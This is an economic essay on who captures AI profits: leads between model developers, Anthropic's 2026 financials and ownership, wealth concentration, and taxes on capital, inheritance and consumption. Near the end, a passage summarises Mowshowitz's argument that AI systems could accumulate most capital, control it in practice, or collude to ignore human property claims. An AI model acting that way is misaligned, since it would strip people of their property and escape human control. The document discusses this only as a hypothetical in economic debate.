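The effect on income could be just as large. Suppose the value of AI's work rises in proportion to capability, and the leader keeps half the value of tasks that only its model can do. Once the followers catch up on a task, the leader earns nothing extra from it.

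| Capability doubles every | Size of a six-month lead | Share of AI's current value that only the leader can provide | Leader's share of AI's current value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2 times | 50% | 25% |
| 3 months | 4 times | 75% | 38% |
| 1 month | 64 times | 98% | 49% |

These shares are far above Nordhaus's 2%, but his figure is a share of an innovation's value over all time. At the same 9% discount rate, a leader that kept half the value of an innovation for six months would also get only about 2% of its value over all time. The leader's share is large in the table because nearly all of AI's value is new. Six months after progress stops, the leader earns nothing extra, although it may by then have invested its profits in something more durable.

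The example assumes that the followers stay exactly six months behind. They might catch up, since copying is easier than inventing, or fall further behind, because the leader's better models do better research. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill between companies could turn into large differences in power. The leader would also need enough chips to use its ideas. Some improvements in training only help at a larger scale, so a company that discovers them may have to build more data centers before its models get much better.

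### Why a lead may not become profit

The table assumes that the leader keeps half the value of its lead, which may be too high a share. A customer who can get the work done elsewhere won't pay much more than the next-best option costs.

If the second-best model needs $10 of computing to write the $100 report from the earlier example, competition among the followers pushes their price down to $10. A leader that is twice as efficient can write the same report for $5, charge just under $10 and make nearly $5. If it is 64 times as efficient, its cost falls to 16 cents and its profit rises to nearly $9.84. The lead has grown 32-fold, but the profit hasn't quite doubled. The customer is about $90 better off in both cases, because the price is still just under $10.

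A lead is more profitable when the leader's model can do a job that no other model can, because the customer's next-best option is then often a person. If people charge $80 for the job, the leader can charge almost $80 until a rival model learns to do it. So the profit from a lead depends on how many valuable jobs the second-best model can't do, which an efficiency figure like 64 doesn't measure.

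Rivals have many ways to catch up with a leading AI company. Employees take what they know to new jobs, and researchers publish their work. Competitors can train their own models on the answers the leader's models give, which is called *distillation*. Even the news that a method works helps a team decide what to try.

The most direct threat to prices is *open-weight* models, whose developers publish the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone with suitable chips can run it. Companies that run such a model for customers don't have to recover the cost of training it, and they compete with each other, so its price tends towards the cost of computing. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, but a business has no reason to pay for the extra capability if it only needs a simple task done, such as sorting customer emails. *The Reaction of Financial Markets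 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) gives evidence that open models already match closed ones on several economically valuable tasks at much lower prices, and that some American companies have moved work to Chinese models to save money.

However, a free model can still be expensive to use. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, matched the best closed models and cost about as much to use. Customers usually pay by the *token*, the word fragment that a model reads or writes. A model that costs half as much per token but needs twice as many tokens for the same job saves them nothing, and a slow model makes them wait longer. After accounting for token use and speed, the same study finds that Kimi K3 had no clear economic advantage over its closed competitors. Its release is therefore weak evidence that open models will force down prices for the most capable models, though the evidence is stronger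 for ordinary tasks.

Open models also depend on somebody continuing to pay for them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) treats openness as a business decision that a company can reverse. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025 but launched Muse Spark in 2026 without releasing its weights. OpenAI kept its best models closed but added some open ones. Publishing a model can attract developers who build on it, and people have published more than 150,000 adaptations of Alibaba's Qwen models. But publishing also makes it easier for customers to leave later. A company that thinks it is about to take the lead has less reason to publish than one that is trying to catch up.

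### How concentrated the market is

Economists disagree about whether the AI industry naturally becomes dominated by a few large companies. In *The AI Regime*, Moggi (2026) argues that it does, because developers improve models largely by using more computing power and data, which only rich companies can afford, and each round of investment makes the next one easier. Moggi adds that very high revenue per employee at AI companies may reflect their power to set prices and control access more than how much their workers produce.

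Model developers are less concentrated in the available counts than this argument would suggest. A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all companies' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and twenty equal companies score 500. American antitrust officials call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the industry's supply chain, gives a score of about 490 for the organizations that produced leading models in 2025. But three companies held 63% of the cloud computing market, which supplies many of those developers with chips.

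A low score for developers doesn't rule out large profits. The score reflects which organizations produce leading models, not how much money they make, so a laboratory with few customers can count as much as OpenAI. But when the same study groups developers by country, the score rose from about 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 by 2026, close to what two equal competitors would score. In 2025, Chinese organizations released 79 of 164 leading models and American ones released 68.

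Much of the competition facing American companies therefore comes from China. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter, a service where software developers buy access to many companies' models, while American developers had 33%. OpenRouter's customers can switch models easily and probably care more than most about price, so these shares don't describe the whole market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), which tracks downloads of open models, shows influence spreading from big companies to independent developers, then towards Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Those Chinese companies could end up dominating open models.

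Governments could remove some of this pressure on prices by restricting Chinese models, which Western governments have debated because of worries about privacy, security and dependence on a rival country. If the United States barred those models, the next-best option for many American customers would be a more expensive American model, so American AI companies could charge more.

### What could protect the profits

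Chips offer the strongest protection, because a rival that knows all the leader's secrets still needs computing power to train and run a comparable model. The price ceiling in the $100 example holds only if the followers have spare capacity. If they can serve only a tenth of the customers, the leader can charge the rest much more than $10. A company that reserves chips years ahead lowers its own costs and leaves fewer chips for competitors.

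Secrecy is cheap and has no legal time limit, but it fails once enough people know the secret. Trammell notes that publishing details of a technology can destroy much of its value. If AI does more of the research, fewer employees may need to know how a model works, which would make secrets easier to keep. But trailing companies' AI systems could also get better at rediscovering those secrets.

Patents fit AI research poorly. A patent can give an inventor about 20 years of exclusive use, but in return the inventor must publish how the invention works. American courts don't allow patents on abstract ideas, so many algorithms are hard to patent. They also require a human inventor, so a discovery that AI made without a significant human contribution may not qualify. Patents could matter more for the drugs, materials and machines that people develop with AI's help.

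Contracts can forbid customers from training competing models on an AI company's answers, but the company has to detect violations first. Long-term deals can also keep customers from leaving. Sacra, a data company, reports that about 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the year to September 2026. Customers that size can bargain for discounts and afford to test a competitor's model.

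A company could also keep its best model to itself. Competitors couldn't then train on its answers, and the company could use it to design software, chips or drugs and sell those instead. The price of a new drug depends on the next-best treatment, which may be much worse, rather than on the next-best AI model. This might be the most profitable use of a large lead. But such products take time to design, test and sell, and until they sell, the company has to pay for its chips without the revenue it could have earned from selling access to the model.

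AI companies pursue self-improvement partly to keep up with rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's plans to sell shares to the public, Mowshowitz (2026) describes "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, as the core of the business plan, and says the company claims it will otherwise lose to its rivals. If every leading company closes the loop at about the same time, none gains much of a lead, and customers get better models at competitive prices.

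### Where the money went in 2026

The best recent evidence on an AI company's profits is Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with American regulators on November 2. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion, about 12 times as much as a year earlier. The company nevertheless went from an operating profit to an operating loss. In the table, the computing figures come from Sacra and the others from Nolan.

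| Anthropic, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $11.6 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Operating expenses | $10.6 billion | $17.5 billion |
| Operating profit or loss | $974 million profit | $567 million loss |
| Revenue per dollar spent on computing and infrastructure | $2.08 | $1.72 |
| Operating margin before stock pay and charitable charges | 19% | 15% |

Anthropic spent 48 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter and 58 cents in the third. The increase came mainly from about $5 billion of computing that it bought on short notice, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Anthropic says this costs significantly more than computing under its multi-year deals. When customers wanted more AI than Anthropic had enough chips to supply, the owners of spare chips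 received part of the gain.

Price competition had a smaller effect. Cheaper new models and contractual discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters, Nolan reports. Without them, third-quarter revenue would have been about 3.5% higher if customers had used the models just as much. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of the revenue came from customers paying for the tokens they used, and a smaller part from subscriptions. Customers who pay by use can easily send their next job to another company, but they kept sending more jobs to Anthropic, so they evidently valued its lead.

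Anthropic may still be able to make money from its models despite the $567 million loss. The loss includes $2 billion of non-cash charges for a program that matches employees' donations, and the company was also spending on models it had not yet released. Its much larger net loss of $23.3 billion came mostly from an accounting charge for a rise in the value of notes that investors can convert into shares. But an AI company has to keep spending on new models to hold its position, so that spending can't simply be counted as profit.

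Anthropic has also committed to pay suppliers about $895.4 billion, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That equals about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that the total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion of expected computing payments. The commitments should replace expensive short-term computing with cheaper capacity. They could pay off enormously if revenue keeps growing, but Anthropic will owe the money even if prices fall sharply.

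OpenAI's payments to its supplier were even larger relative to its revenue in 2025. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI had $13.07 billion of revenue and $34 billion of costs, based on figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. Close to half of the costs were payments to Microsoft, so OpenAI paid a single supplier more than it received from all its customers. Microsoft had its own costs to cover, so not all of that money was profit.

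Chipmakers have kept much more. Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, made a net profit of $31.9 billion on revenue of $57.0 billion in the quarter that ended in October 2025, or 56 cents per dollar of revenue. Nvidia faced few close competitors and sold to AI companies and cloud providers that were all trying to expand at once.

### Who collects when models become plentiful

The difference between Nvidia and its customers follows from the general rule that the largest profits go to whoever owns the input that is hardest to get more of. If ten companies have equally good models but there are only enough chips for half the work that customers want, customers bid up the price of AI. Each company would rather pay a little more for chips than lose customers to the others, so the companies bid up the price of chips until most of the extra money goes to the chip owners.

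High profits also encourage other companies to make chips, and AI that is good at research could help them design competitive ones. If chips become plentiful, electricity and sites where companies can build may become scarce instead. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to reporting by The Economist that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Such cancellations make sites that have a power connection and permission to build more valuable.

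Land is the hardest of these to produce more of. British landowners profited from the railways because a company that needed a continuous strip of land had to pay whoever owned the next field. Some land is still very cheap. Trammell points out that the price of a median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Such land could become much more valuable if people covered it with solar panels and robot factories. An AI company that expected its rivals to catch up could buy land, power plants and chip factories while it was still ahead, and its owners would keep earning income from them after its models were no longer better than its rivals'.

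## Who owns AI capital, and whether ownership would narrow

Companies own most of the chips, models and data centers that AI needs, so the income from them goes largely to shareholders. The argument that a few owners could capture the gains from AI depends on how few shareholders there are now and whether their number will shrink.

### Who owns American companies

Trammell and Patel give the distribution of publicly traded stock among American households in 2023:

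| Households, by wealth | Share of public stock |
|---|---|
| Richest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. Economists often summarize inequality with the *Gini coefficient*, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel estimate it is above 0.9 for public stock.

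If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth is now. But the poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house doesn't help produce chips, robots or electricity, so its owner would probably gain much less from automation than a shareholder would.

Ownership of companies that aren't on a stock exchange is narrower still. These closely held companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19% now. Trammell and Patel think this is mainly because more of a company's value now comes from technology that outsiders find hard to assess. Small investors offer less for shares in such a company than large investors who can afford to examine it, so the company has less to gain from listing.

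The richest Americans' share of the country's wealth is also at a record. *Buffett, Huang and the Billionaire Era* (Rattner, 2026) reports that the top 0.01%, about 26,000 adults worth at least $125 million each, held 12.1% in 2025. *Wealth Inequality Hits Worst Point in American History* (Wilkins, 2026) gives 11.8% for a peak during the First World War and 10.4% for 1929, and credits the estimates to the economists Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman. The share later fell to a low of 2.5% in 1978. Rattner attributes the rise since then to stock prices growing faster than wages, to tax cuts and, most recently, to the technology boom, so AI can explain only the latest part of the rise.

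### The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which also has an AI division, went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.77 trillion. Anthropic followed in November at $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) puts Musk's fortune at $900 billion. That is about 3% of American GDP, compared with about 2% for the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller at his richest.

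According to Anthropic's final prospectus, Amazon has 14.6% of the shares and Google has 13.4% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Each of the seven founders has between 237 million and 241 million shares (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here’s who’s getting the richest from Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO*), and together they hold about 13%.

Those percentages leave out shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports from the filing that staff held about 1.8 billion options, which let them buy shares at an average price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other stock awards. Amazon also has notes that could become about 1.5 billion more shares, although a cap on its stake currently prevents this. At the offer price of $83, a valuation of $1.5 trillion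 implies about 18 billion shares in total. On that count, the split is roughly as follows:

| Owner | Share of Anthropic |
|---|---|
| Seven founders | 9% |
| Staff, through options and awards | 16% |
| Amazon, including all its notes | 19% |
| Google | 10% |
| Anthropic's public benefit fund | 5% |
| Venture firms, buyers in the offering and others | 41% |

Smith (2026), in *AI people are very, very, very, very rich*, quotes a similar estimate of 10% for founders and 17% for staff. So seven founders and about 5,300 employees have claims on a quarter of the company. Smith also cites a comparison in which their combined wealth equals that of the poorest third of Americans.

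The outside owners are more numerous. Anthropic has more than 400 venture investors, and no venture firm owns more than 5%. Amazon and Google are public companies, so their 29% stake belongs indirectly to their shareholders. If those shareholders resembled American stockholders in general, the richest 1% of households would own about 16% of Anthropic through the two companies, and the poorest half would own about 0.3%.

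Control is much more concentrated than ownership, so the ownership table alone is a poor guide to political power. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share that gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters but no claim on profits. Amazon's and Google's shares carry no votes. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, can elect a majority of the board.

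Ordinary savers can now buy shares in the listed AI companies, which partly addresses Trammell and Patel's worry that they cannot, but most of the growth in value so far came before the listings. In March 2025, investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion. Its valuation at the listing 20 months later was about 24 times as high, though part of the increase was money that later investors put in. The shares closed at about $97 on the first day and had fallen to about $85 by the following afternoon.

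### How ownership narrows

When people live entirely on income from capital, their wealth grows at a simple rate:

growth of wealth = return on wealth × fraction of income saved

Suppose a rich group owns 30% of all wealth, earns 10% a year and saves 90% of that income. Its wealth grows 9% a year. Everyone else earns 6% and saves 70%, so their wealth grows 4.2% a year. After 50 years,

rich group's wealth / everyone else's wealth = 30/70 × (1.09/1.042)^50 ≈ 4.1

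The rich group owns about 57% of all wealth after 25 years, 80% after 50 and 97% after 100. In the first 50 years, its wealth grows 74-fold, while everyone else's grows nearly eightfold.

Unequal returns matter more than unequal saving in this example. If both groups earned 10% but saved 90% and 70%, the rich group's share after 50 years would be 52%. If both saved 90% but earned 10% and 6%, that share would be 70%.

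Wages currently slow this process. Suppose everyone else owns 400 units of wealth, earns 60 units a year in wages and saves a tenth of those wages. The 6 units saved raise the annual growth of their wealth from 4.2% to 5.7%. If automation cuts their wages to 10 units, saving a tenth adds only 0.25 percentage points. Wages also let people build wealth without an inheritance. Trammell and Patel expect that to stop under full automation, so that a child's wealth would depend on how much the parents own and how much of it they pass on.

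Poor countries could also lose a way to catch up with rich ones. They have often grown faster than rich countries by importing machines and methods that make their workers more productive. If machines can run without those workers, each country's relative income would stay roughly in proportion to the capital it already has. Natural resources would help only a little, since they earn about 5% of the world's income and foreigners own many of them, including about half of those in South Africa.

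### When the distribution would freeze

If everyone earned the same return, saved the same fraction, paid the same tax rate and suffered no shocks, everyone's wealth would grow at the same pace. The rich group in the example would still own 30% after 50 or 500 years. Automation alone therefore doesn't make ownership keep narrowing.

The frozen distribution could still be extremely unequal. Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95, whereas the highest recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Someone who owned nothing at the start would still own nothing at the end, because they would have no income to save.

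Differences in risk-taking could also change how wealth is distributed. Suppose everyone can take a bet each year with a 60% chance of doubling their stake and a 40% chance of losing it. If someone stakes 20% of their wealth each year, it grows about 2% a year over the long run. Someone who stakes nothing neither gains nor loses, someone who stakes 40% slowly loses money, and someone who stakes everything will soon have nothing. The *Kelly rule* gives the stake with the fastest long-run growth, which here is 20%. According to Trammell and Patel, if everyone saves the same fraction and has the same opportunities, people who invest close to this rule will almost certainly end up with nearly all the wealth, given enough time.

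### Why the rich may keep earning more

Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with endowment size. He attributed this to large funds being able to hire better managers and access more kinds of investment.

AI could give small savers much better advice than they get now, but it wouldn't necessarily remove the advantage of being rich. If the best investment research costs $1 million a year in computing, it would take 0.1% of a $1 billion fortune each year, but all of a $1 million saver's money in the first year. The advantage would shrink if good research became cheaper or if small savers could share the cost.

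The other large difference Trammell and Patel describe is access to young companies. A significant part of economic growth comes from small companies that expand quickly by taking customers from established ones. Most of them are private while they grow, so the gains go to founders, early employees and large investors. Ordinary savers get some exposure when public companies buy stakes in them, as Amazon did with Anthropic, or when banks lend out deposits.

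Founders and early employees have also created turnover among the rich, because many of them did not start with great fortunes. Anthropic's staff are a recent example. That turnover would end if AI took over the work of founding companies.

If a few people held nearly all the money, stock exchanges might become less useful, because companies list partly to reach more investors. That is a long way off. SpaceX and Anthropic raised at least $156 billion in their offerings, which suggests that even the most valuable AI companies still want money from the public.

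### Heirs, gifts and politics

The capture argument also assumes that nothing disperses the fortunes. Heirs split them, but growth can outpace the division. If a rich family's wealth grows 9% a year and other families' wealth grows 4.2%, then over a 30-year generation the rich family's wealth multiplies about 13-fold and the others' about 3.4-fold. The rich family would need almost four times as many heirs as other families to stop each heir from getting relatively richer. Splitting the fortune also doesn't reduce the family's total wealth.

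Heirs who spend their inheritance are a bigger threat to a fortune. Wealthy parents can already use trusts that pay their descendants an income without letting them spend the capital. Trammell and Patel expect more families to use them, because a family that spent its capital could never earn it back through work. Mowshowitz argues in *Dos Capital* that inheritance may not break up fortunes at all, because AI advanced enough to do all work would probably also cure aging, and owners who don't die leave nothing to heirs.

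Owners could instead give their fortunes away. Anthropic's founders have each pledged 80% of their shares, worth well over $100 billion at current prices, but the pledges are not legally binding. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" and argued that those who profit most from AI should be willing to give up wealth and power.

Giving shares to a foundation disperses the capital only as fast as the foundation spends it. American law generally requires foundations to spend 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earns 10% and spends 5% still grows 5% a year, faster than everyone else's wealth in the earlier example. The 5% rule would barely slow a foundation's growth at the much higher returns that Trammell and Patel expect under full automation.

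Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) describes a corporate version of the same idea. The company committed 5% of its shares to a fund, subject to stockholders' approval, and its board may add 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund might support charities or pay groups of people directly. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, so the shares stay under the company's control until the fund gives the money away.

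Governments have dispersed fortunes on a larger scale than donors have. Between 1929 and 1978, the share of American wealth held by the top 0.01% fell by about three-quarters. Rattner attributes the fall to steep income and estate taxes, financial regulation, and the spread of pensions and home ownership. This decline, which happened without a general seizure of property, is the strongest evidence that concentration of wealth can reverse.

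It also happened when the economy needed nearly everyone's work. Some economists and political scientists argue that democracy spread because industry depended on workers who could organize and strike, and that it might not survive once machines replaced them. A government with a robotic army also would not need popular support to put down a revolt. Trammell and Patel answer that people can have power because they can do great damage, as well as because they are useful, but their example is biological weapons, which would be a worrying basis for democracy.

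If democracy lasts, they think redistribution could become easier in some ways, because governments would no longer need to preserve large rewards for hard work and voters tend to see inherited income as less deserved than wages. Voters may still refuse. In November 2026 Californians rejected Proposition 40, a 5% tax on people with more than $1 billion in assets, although the state has only a little over 200 billionaires. Mowshowitz expects a democracy with extreme inequality to redistribute on a huge scale, but he opposes wealth taxes under today's conditions because he expects the affected people and companies to leave.

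### Whether people would keep the capital

Mowshowitz's main objection to Trammell and Patel is that they implicitly assume people will remain the owners. If the law lets AI systems own property, the ones that aim for the highest return will save nearly everything and invest better than people do. Suppose AI systems start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows 10% a year while people's grows 6%. The AI systems would own about 29% of all wealth after 100 years and 94% after 200. With a wider gap in growth rates, this would happen much sooner.

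Mowshowitz thinks an economy in which AI does most of the work would struggle to function if AI systems were denied the right to own anything and could not hold money or make contracts. They might also control capital in practice while people remained its legal owners.

He also doubts that property rights would last. Shares have value because courts and police enforce the owner's claim, and such claims have often failed when power changed hands. Capable AI systems might see no reason to honor human claims, or might agree to respect each other's property and take everyone else's. Governments might also forbid anyone to own so much.

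This objection is stronger for the distant future Trammell and Patel describe than for the next few decades, when courts still work and AI companies have human shareholders. If AI systems or a military faction took the capital, neither today's shareholders nor most other people would capture the gains. The narrower conclusion is that a stake in an AI company doesn't guarantee a permanent share of those gains.

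Mowshowitz questions whether inequality among owners would matter in such a rich world. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and an end to aging while other people owned galaxies. But he grants that large fortunes can buy political power, and that this gives people good reason to fear inequality.

### What a tax on capital would cost

Trammell and Patel propose a worldwide tax on capital, with rates that rise steeply with wealth. In the example of the rich group, either an annual tax of 4.4% on the group's wealth or a 53% tax on its income from capital would reduce the growth of that wealth from 9% to 4.2% and hold the group's share at 30%. Both figures assume that the group doesn't change how it saves and invests, and that nobody else pays the tax.

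The tax reduces saving even if the rich don't change their behavior, because they would have saved most of the money it takes. In today's economy, lower saving has a limited effect on growth. If capital earns a third of income and the saving rate falls by 40%, output in the standard growth model ends up about 23% lower than it would have been. It then grows as fast as before, because better technology drives long-run growth.

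When machines can produce more machines without workers, saving less slows growth permanently. Suppose capital earns 20% a year after depreciation and owners save half their income, so the economy grows 10% a year. If the government takes 40% of capital income and gives it to people who spend it all, growth falls to 6%. After 50 years the economy is 18 times its original size, compared with 117 times without the tax.

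A lower tax could eventually give its recipients more. In the same economy, a 5% tax leaves growth at 9.5%, so although it pays an eighth as much as the 40% tax in the first year, it pays more after about 64 years. Mowshowitz argues that in a vastly richer economy a very small tax could keep everyone comfortable. Such a tax would do little to stop ownership from narrowing, so the case for a high tax has to rest on the distribution of power, or on the interests of people alive before the lower tax caught up. A government could also reduce the loss of growth by investing the revenue, for example through a public wealth fund.

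### Capital flight

A country that raises taxes on capital when others don't may lose capital to them. Owners rarely move a factory, but they can build the next one somewhere else. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries. When one country raises its tax, the investor puts all new investment into the other. At a return of 5% a year, it takes roughly a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much of the investor's capital as the high-tax one, but at a return of 100% it takes less than a year.

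Other effects of automation would make moving easier. Chips that become obsolete quickly need frequent replacement, and owners could install the replacements in another country. Robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce. Some might operate at sea or in space, outside any country's borders.

Large countries can currently pressure small tax havens. In 2010 the United States threatened foreign banks with a 30% tax on payments from America unless they reported their American customers, and Switzerland gave up its banking secrecy. The threat worked because havens had small economies. A haven that attracted most of the world's self-multiplying capital could outgrow the countries trying to pressure it.

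This is why Trammell and Patel want the tax to be global, though they admit that getting every country to agree would be very hard. Mowshowitz is less worried about feasibility on Earth, because governments can restrict the movement of capital and force weaker countries to cooperate. He thinks the obstacle is that the main powers might not want to.

### Whether workers would pay the tax

Albrecht argues that even a perfectly coordinated tax could hurt workers while wages still matter. Owners can avoid the tax by spending instead of saving, and then nobody builds the machines that would have made workers more productive.

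Suppose savers insist on earning 4% a year after tax and depreciation, and machines lose 6% of their value a year. A machine has to earn 10% of its cost. Now the government takes half of the return left after depreciation. The machine has to earn 14%, which covers depreciation, 4% for the government and 4% for the owner. Owners stop replacing worn-out machines until scarcity raises the return to 14%. The table shows the long-run result in two economies that each start with 100 units of output:

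| | Capital share 33%, elasticity 1 | Capital share 70%, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Wages before the tax | 67 | 30 |
| Wages after the tax | 56 | 18 |
| Tax revenue | 8 | 5 |
| Wages plus all the revenue | 64 | 23 |

Workers lose in both cases even if the government gives them all the revenue it collects. The loss is much larger in the economy that resembles Albrecht's transition scenario. Albrecht attributes this to easy substitution between machines and workers, which makes owners cut back more when a tax raises the cost of capital. In the standard model, though, the wage loss from a small tax depends on capital's share of income and not separately on the elasticity of substitution. Easy substitution makes the loss worse mainly by raising that share.

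The result depends heavily on savers refusing to accept a return below 4%. People with more money than they could ever spend may keep saving at 2%, and then more of the tax falls on them. The result also describes the long run. Owners can't recover the cost of machines they have already bought, so a new tax would take money from them for some years before wages fell much.

Albrecht's objection would no longer apply if labor earned almost nothing, because there would be almost no wages left to reduce. But the same tax could be harmful in the decades before that, and nobody knows how many decades there would be. While labor still earns a substantial share, Albrecht thinks governments can rely on familiar policies such as wage subsidies and education.

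### Taxes on inheritance, land and consumption

Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than annual taxes on capital do. About half of what people leave behind is money they kept in case they lived longer, and most people care less about their heirs' spending than their own. Trammell and Patel therefore favor taxing large inheritances heavily and adding to small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn. Mowshowitz replies that an inheritance tax high enough to matter would badly distort people's choices, and would collect nothing from owners who never died.

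Taxes on land and other natural resources avoid two of the main problems. Owners can't move land abroad, and taxing it doesn't reduce how much there is. But the tax can't exceed what the land earns, or nobody will want to own it. Since natural resources earn about 5% of income, such a tax could fund some public spending but could not prevent extreme inequality. It could raise more if land became scarcer.

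A flat tax on consumption reduces growth the least. Suppose a saver gives up $100 of spending now, earns 10%, and has $110 to spend next year. A flat consumption tax reduces what the money buys by the same proportion in both years, so waiting still brings 10% more goods. A 50% tax on capital income would leave the saver only $105, which makes waiting less worthwhile.

The tax can still redistribute a great deal if the government returns the revenue in equal payments. With a 20% tax and average spending of $100,000, everyone receives $20,000. Someone who spends $20,000 pays $4,000 and gains $16,000 overall. Economists who care mainly about inequality in living standards, such as Tom Holden, prefer this to taxing capital.

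A consumption tax does not stop ownership from narrowing, because people who save nearly everything pay almost nothing. The family in the 100-unit economy, which earns 45 units after automation and spends 1, would pay half a unit under a 50% consumption tax, or about 1% of its income. Raising the rate for big spenders would help only if they expected the higher rate to last. Otherwise, they could put off spending until a government lowered it. Trammell and Patel also consider a rule that would force the rich to spend a minimum amount. Mowshowitz points out that AI systems don't consume in the ordinary sense, so a consumption tax would fall on people and let AI-owned capital grow untaxed.

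## How much the very rich spend, and what that limits

The spending argument depends on the claim that the very rich spend little of each extra dollar. Economists have good evidence that people save a larger share of their income as they get richer. But almost all of that evidence comes from groups much larger than the wealthiest 0.01%, so the claim about the very rich is partly an extrapolation.

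Trammell cites studies by Dynan and colleagues in 2004 and by Saez and Zucman in 2016 that found that the rich save more than the poor. Piketty attributed this to the rich needing less of their income for necessities. Trammell doubts this is the main reason, because saving keeps rising with income even among people who could pay for necessities many times over.

*Estimating the Marginal Propensity to Consume*, which uses a survey of American families from 1999 to 2013, finds that wealthier families spend a smaller share of any increase in income. It compares fifths of the population, though, and most people in the wealthiest fifth are far from being billionaires. Gaillard, Hellwig and colleagues (2023) look more closely at the very wealthy and find that models in which high investment returns alone produce huge fortunes get the concentration of consumption wrong. To match the data, they also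 had to assume that people's preferences change as they get wealthier.

### Spending from income and spending from wealth

The marginal propensity to consume can refer to income or to wealth, and the two numbers are very different. Someone with $1 million might receive $40,000 a year in returns and spend all of it. That person spends 100% of their income each year, but only 4% of their wealth.

Beach, Gamber and Moran (2025), in *Wealth Heterogeneity and Consumer Spending*, estimated both numbers for the United States. Between 1964 and 2011, households as a whole spent about 65 cents of an extra dollar of income, leaving out government payments. When their wealth rose by a dollar, they spent about 3.5 cents more a year. The economists then split wealth by the income of its owners:

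| Whose wealth rises by $1 | Extra spending per year |
|---|---|
| The 20% of households with the highest incomes | 0.8 cents |
| Everyone else | 7.5 cents |

They didn't split the 65 cents in the same way, so their results don't show how much of an extra dollar of *income* the rich spend.

The split helps explain why American spending was weak after the 2008 financial crisis even though wealth was growing. The top 20% of earners owned 61% of wealth in the 1990s and 71% in the 2020s, according to Hoham and Yang in *Consumption concentration may be up, adding slightly to economic fragility*. At the rates in the table, that shift alone would cut average spending from about 3.4 cents per dollar of wealth to 2.7 cents, almost exactly the decline Beach and colleagues found.

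Their estimates come from how national totals moved together over time, not from observing individual households. Other estimates differ a lot. Beach and colleagues put spending from stock market wealth at just over 1 cent per dollar, while Ma (2025), in *It's getting harder to separate the stock market from the economy*, reports 5 cents, up from less than 2 cents in 2010.

### Where the 1.6-cent estimate comes from

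Bayraktar uses the Fed economists' rates to estimate how much consumption results when AI profits raise share prices. The wealthiest 10% of American households own 87.4% of corporate stock and mutual funds, and everyone else owns 12.6%. So if the total value of shares rises by a dollar,

extra spending = 0.874 × 0.8 cents + 0.126 × 7.5 cents ≈ 1.6 cents

The calculation combines ownership figures that sort households by wealth with spending rates that sort them by income. This mismatch makes little difference. *The richest 20% are the only ones powering the U.S. economy* (Pringle, 2026) reports that the top 20% by income own almost 90% of stock, which would give about 1.5 cents.

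More than half of the 1.6 cents comes from the small part of the stock market owned by people outside the wealthiest tenth. If the rich came to own the whole market, the estimate would fall to 0.8 cents. It could fall further if billionaires spend at a lower rate than the top 20% as a whole, which seems likely.

These spending figures are per dollar of share value, and can be converted to shares of profit. *The Economy and the Tenuously Resilient Consumer* (Zandi, 2026), by the chief economist at Moody's Analytics, an economic research firm, puts the value of American public companies at about 20 times their yearly profits after tax. A dollar of share value therefore goes with about 5 cents of profit a year, so owners who spend 1.6 cents per dollar of share value spend about a third of the profit. For the top 20%, 0.8 cents is about 16% of the profit, close to the 20% of income that Imas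 assumes owners spend in his model. With the 5 cents that Ma reports, spending would equal the entire profit.

These percentages are rough, especially for AI companies, whose share prices depend mostly on expected future profits. But they show that the 1.6-cent estimate is compatible with owners spending a substantial part of the profits.

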